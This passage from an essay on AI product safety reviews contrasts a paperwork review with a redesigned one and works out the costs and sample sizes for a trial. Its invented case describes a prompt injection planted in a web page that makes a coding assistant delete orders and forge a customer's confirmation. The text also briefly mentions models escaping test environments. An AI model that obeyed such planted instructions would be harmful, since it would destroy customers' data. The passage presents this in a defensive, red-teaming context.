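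*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) links incomplete checking of AI-written code to a loss of understanding and of a sense of ownership. An engineer who feels no ownership of the permission system may not feel responsible for its hazards either. The study also found that shared team conventions can help people understand code they did not write, and that seniority does not guarantee skill in working with AI. Senior engineers may therefore need this practice as much as junior ones.

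Habits need a trigger, and AI agents can remove it. If an engineer used to open the hazard log whenever she changed the assistant's permissions, she loses that trigger once an agent makes the changes. The company could attach the habit to her approval instead. Before she approves a permissions change, the software would prompt her to type what could go wrong, and only then show her the model's list. Designers call this kind of prompt a cognitive forcing function. Researchers have studied these prompts extensively for AI recommendations, but *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that it is less clear how they work when people review longer AI-written plans. The company should reserve the prompt for a few dangerous kinds of change, because if it appears fifty times a day, she will type anything to get past it.

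If models find ordinary bugs better than people do, a company may no longer need careful engineers to catch them. Relying on models is riskier for hazards that come from the models themselves, such as the escapes from test environments in 2026. Practitioners interviewed by Park and colleagues warned that a model auditing another model may share its blind spots.

### One release review, run in two ways

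In this invented case, a team is preparing a version of the coding assistant that can edit customers' databases.

When the review of an AI assistant is treated as paperwork, it might begin two weeks before launch. A model drafts the assessment from the design documents, lists "data loss" as a risk and marks it as resolved. The engineer corrects the product's name and submits the form. A reviewer with thirty other forms to read that week approves it because every box is filled in, and a senior manager signs it. Nobody has tested whether the assistant can be made to delete data. The engineer gets no reply and learns to expect a review to take half an hour.

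The redesigned review starts before the team writes any permission code. Five engineers meet for an hour and spend the first fifteen minutes working alone, each writing down whom the assistant could hurt and how. One of them realises that an instruction planted in a web page could make the assistant delete a shop's orders. The engineers compare notes before reading a model's questions about what they may have missed.

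Two reviewers, a safety specialist and an engineer from a different product who is taking her turn at reviewing, then read the team's notes. They ask how the team searched for hazards and agree with the team that the assistant must get a customer's confirmation before deleting data. They state in writing that they will block the launch if this protection fails.

Once a prototype exists, the same five engineers spend two hours attacking it. They find that an attacker can forge the customer's confirmation by planting an instruction. They fix the flaw and save the attack as an automatic test that will run on every later version, protecting customers even after the team has forgotten the incident.

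Shortly before launch, an engineer reports that she switched off the confirmation for a demonstration and forgot to turn it back on. The reviewers hold the launch for a day while the team restores and retests the confirmation. They thank her, and the report stays out of her performance review.

Three months later, the reviewers tell the team how often customers refused a deletion the assistant proposed, and which of the other predicted hazards occurred. The engineer who thought of the planted instruction can describe it when she applies for promotion. Once a year, an outside auditor picks several completed reviews at random and talks privately to the people involved.

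| Staff time in hours (invented) | Paperwork | Redesigned review |
|---|---|---|
| Listing hazards | 0.5 | 5 |
| Attacking the prototype | 0 | 10 |
| Reviewers' work | 0.25 | 8 |
| Hearing what happened | 0 | 2.5 |
| Total | 0.75 | 25.5 |

If the company launches 200 products and updates a year, the redesigned review would take 5,100 hours, compared with 150 for the paperwork. If it instead gave the full review only to the 40 riskiest launches and eight others chosen at random, and kept the short form for the remaining 152, the total would fall to 1,338 hours, somewhat less than one person's working year. These figures exclude the time spent fixing hazards and the cost of delayed launches, which could easily be larger.

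### Testing the redesign

The company could find out whether the redesign is worth those hours by introducing it one team at a time, in random order so that managers can't start with their keenest teams. During the rollout, some teams will have the new review while others still have the old one, so news about AI accidents should affect both groups alike.

The trial should mainly measure how engineers behave on work that neither review covers. For example, researchers could record the share of engineers who raise at least one well-founded concern about an unreviewed project within six months. Outside experts who don't know which teams have switched would judge whether each concern is well founded, so that trivial ones don't count. The company should introduce any new reward or reporting channel for every team before the trial starts. Otherwise, reports might increase only because reporting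 had become safer or more profitable.

The simplest version of the trial has two equal groups, one with each review. Suppose that 20% of engineers raise a concern under the old review and the company wants to be able to detect a rise to 30%. It must first choose two error rates. A significance level of 5% means that, if the redesign had no effect, the trial would still have a 5% chance of finding a difference. A power of 80% means that, if the rise to 30% is real, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting it. The number of engineers needed in each group is then

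*n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²*

where *p₁* is 0.2, *p₂* is 0.3 and *p̄* is their average, 0.25. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance level and power. The result is about 293 engineers per group.

This formula treats engineers as independent, but teammates share a manager, a product and a deadline, so they tend to behave alike. The intra-team correlation measures how much, from 0 if teammates are no more alike than engineers from different teams to 1 if they all behave identically. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.05, the company has to multiply the sample by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.45, which brings it to about 425 engineers per group, or 43 teams with each kind of review. A company with only 20 such teams in total could reliably detect only a much larger effect, a rise from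 20% to about 42%.

A staggered rollout needs its own sample-size calculation, because every team contributes results both before and after it switches. Comparing a team with its own past can reduce the number of engineers required, but adjusting for changes over time can increase it. The number also depends on how many teams switch at each step, how often the researchers measure, and how closely a team's results in one period resemble those in the next. The company should also wait before switching the last teams. Once every team has the new review, the researchers have no comparison group and could easily miss a habit that takes six months to form.

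The trial would test the redesign as a whole, so it couldn't show whether rotation, early timing or the power to stop a launch made the difference. A large company could vary one feature at a time in later trials. It could also test whether engineers keep the habit after the requirement ends. It would stop reviewing low-risk projects for randomly chosen teams, keep the release gate for dangerous models, and count how many hazards those engineers still report a year later.
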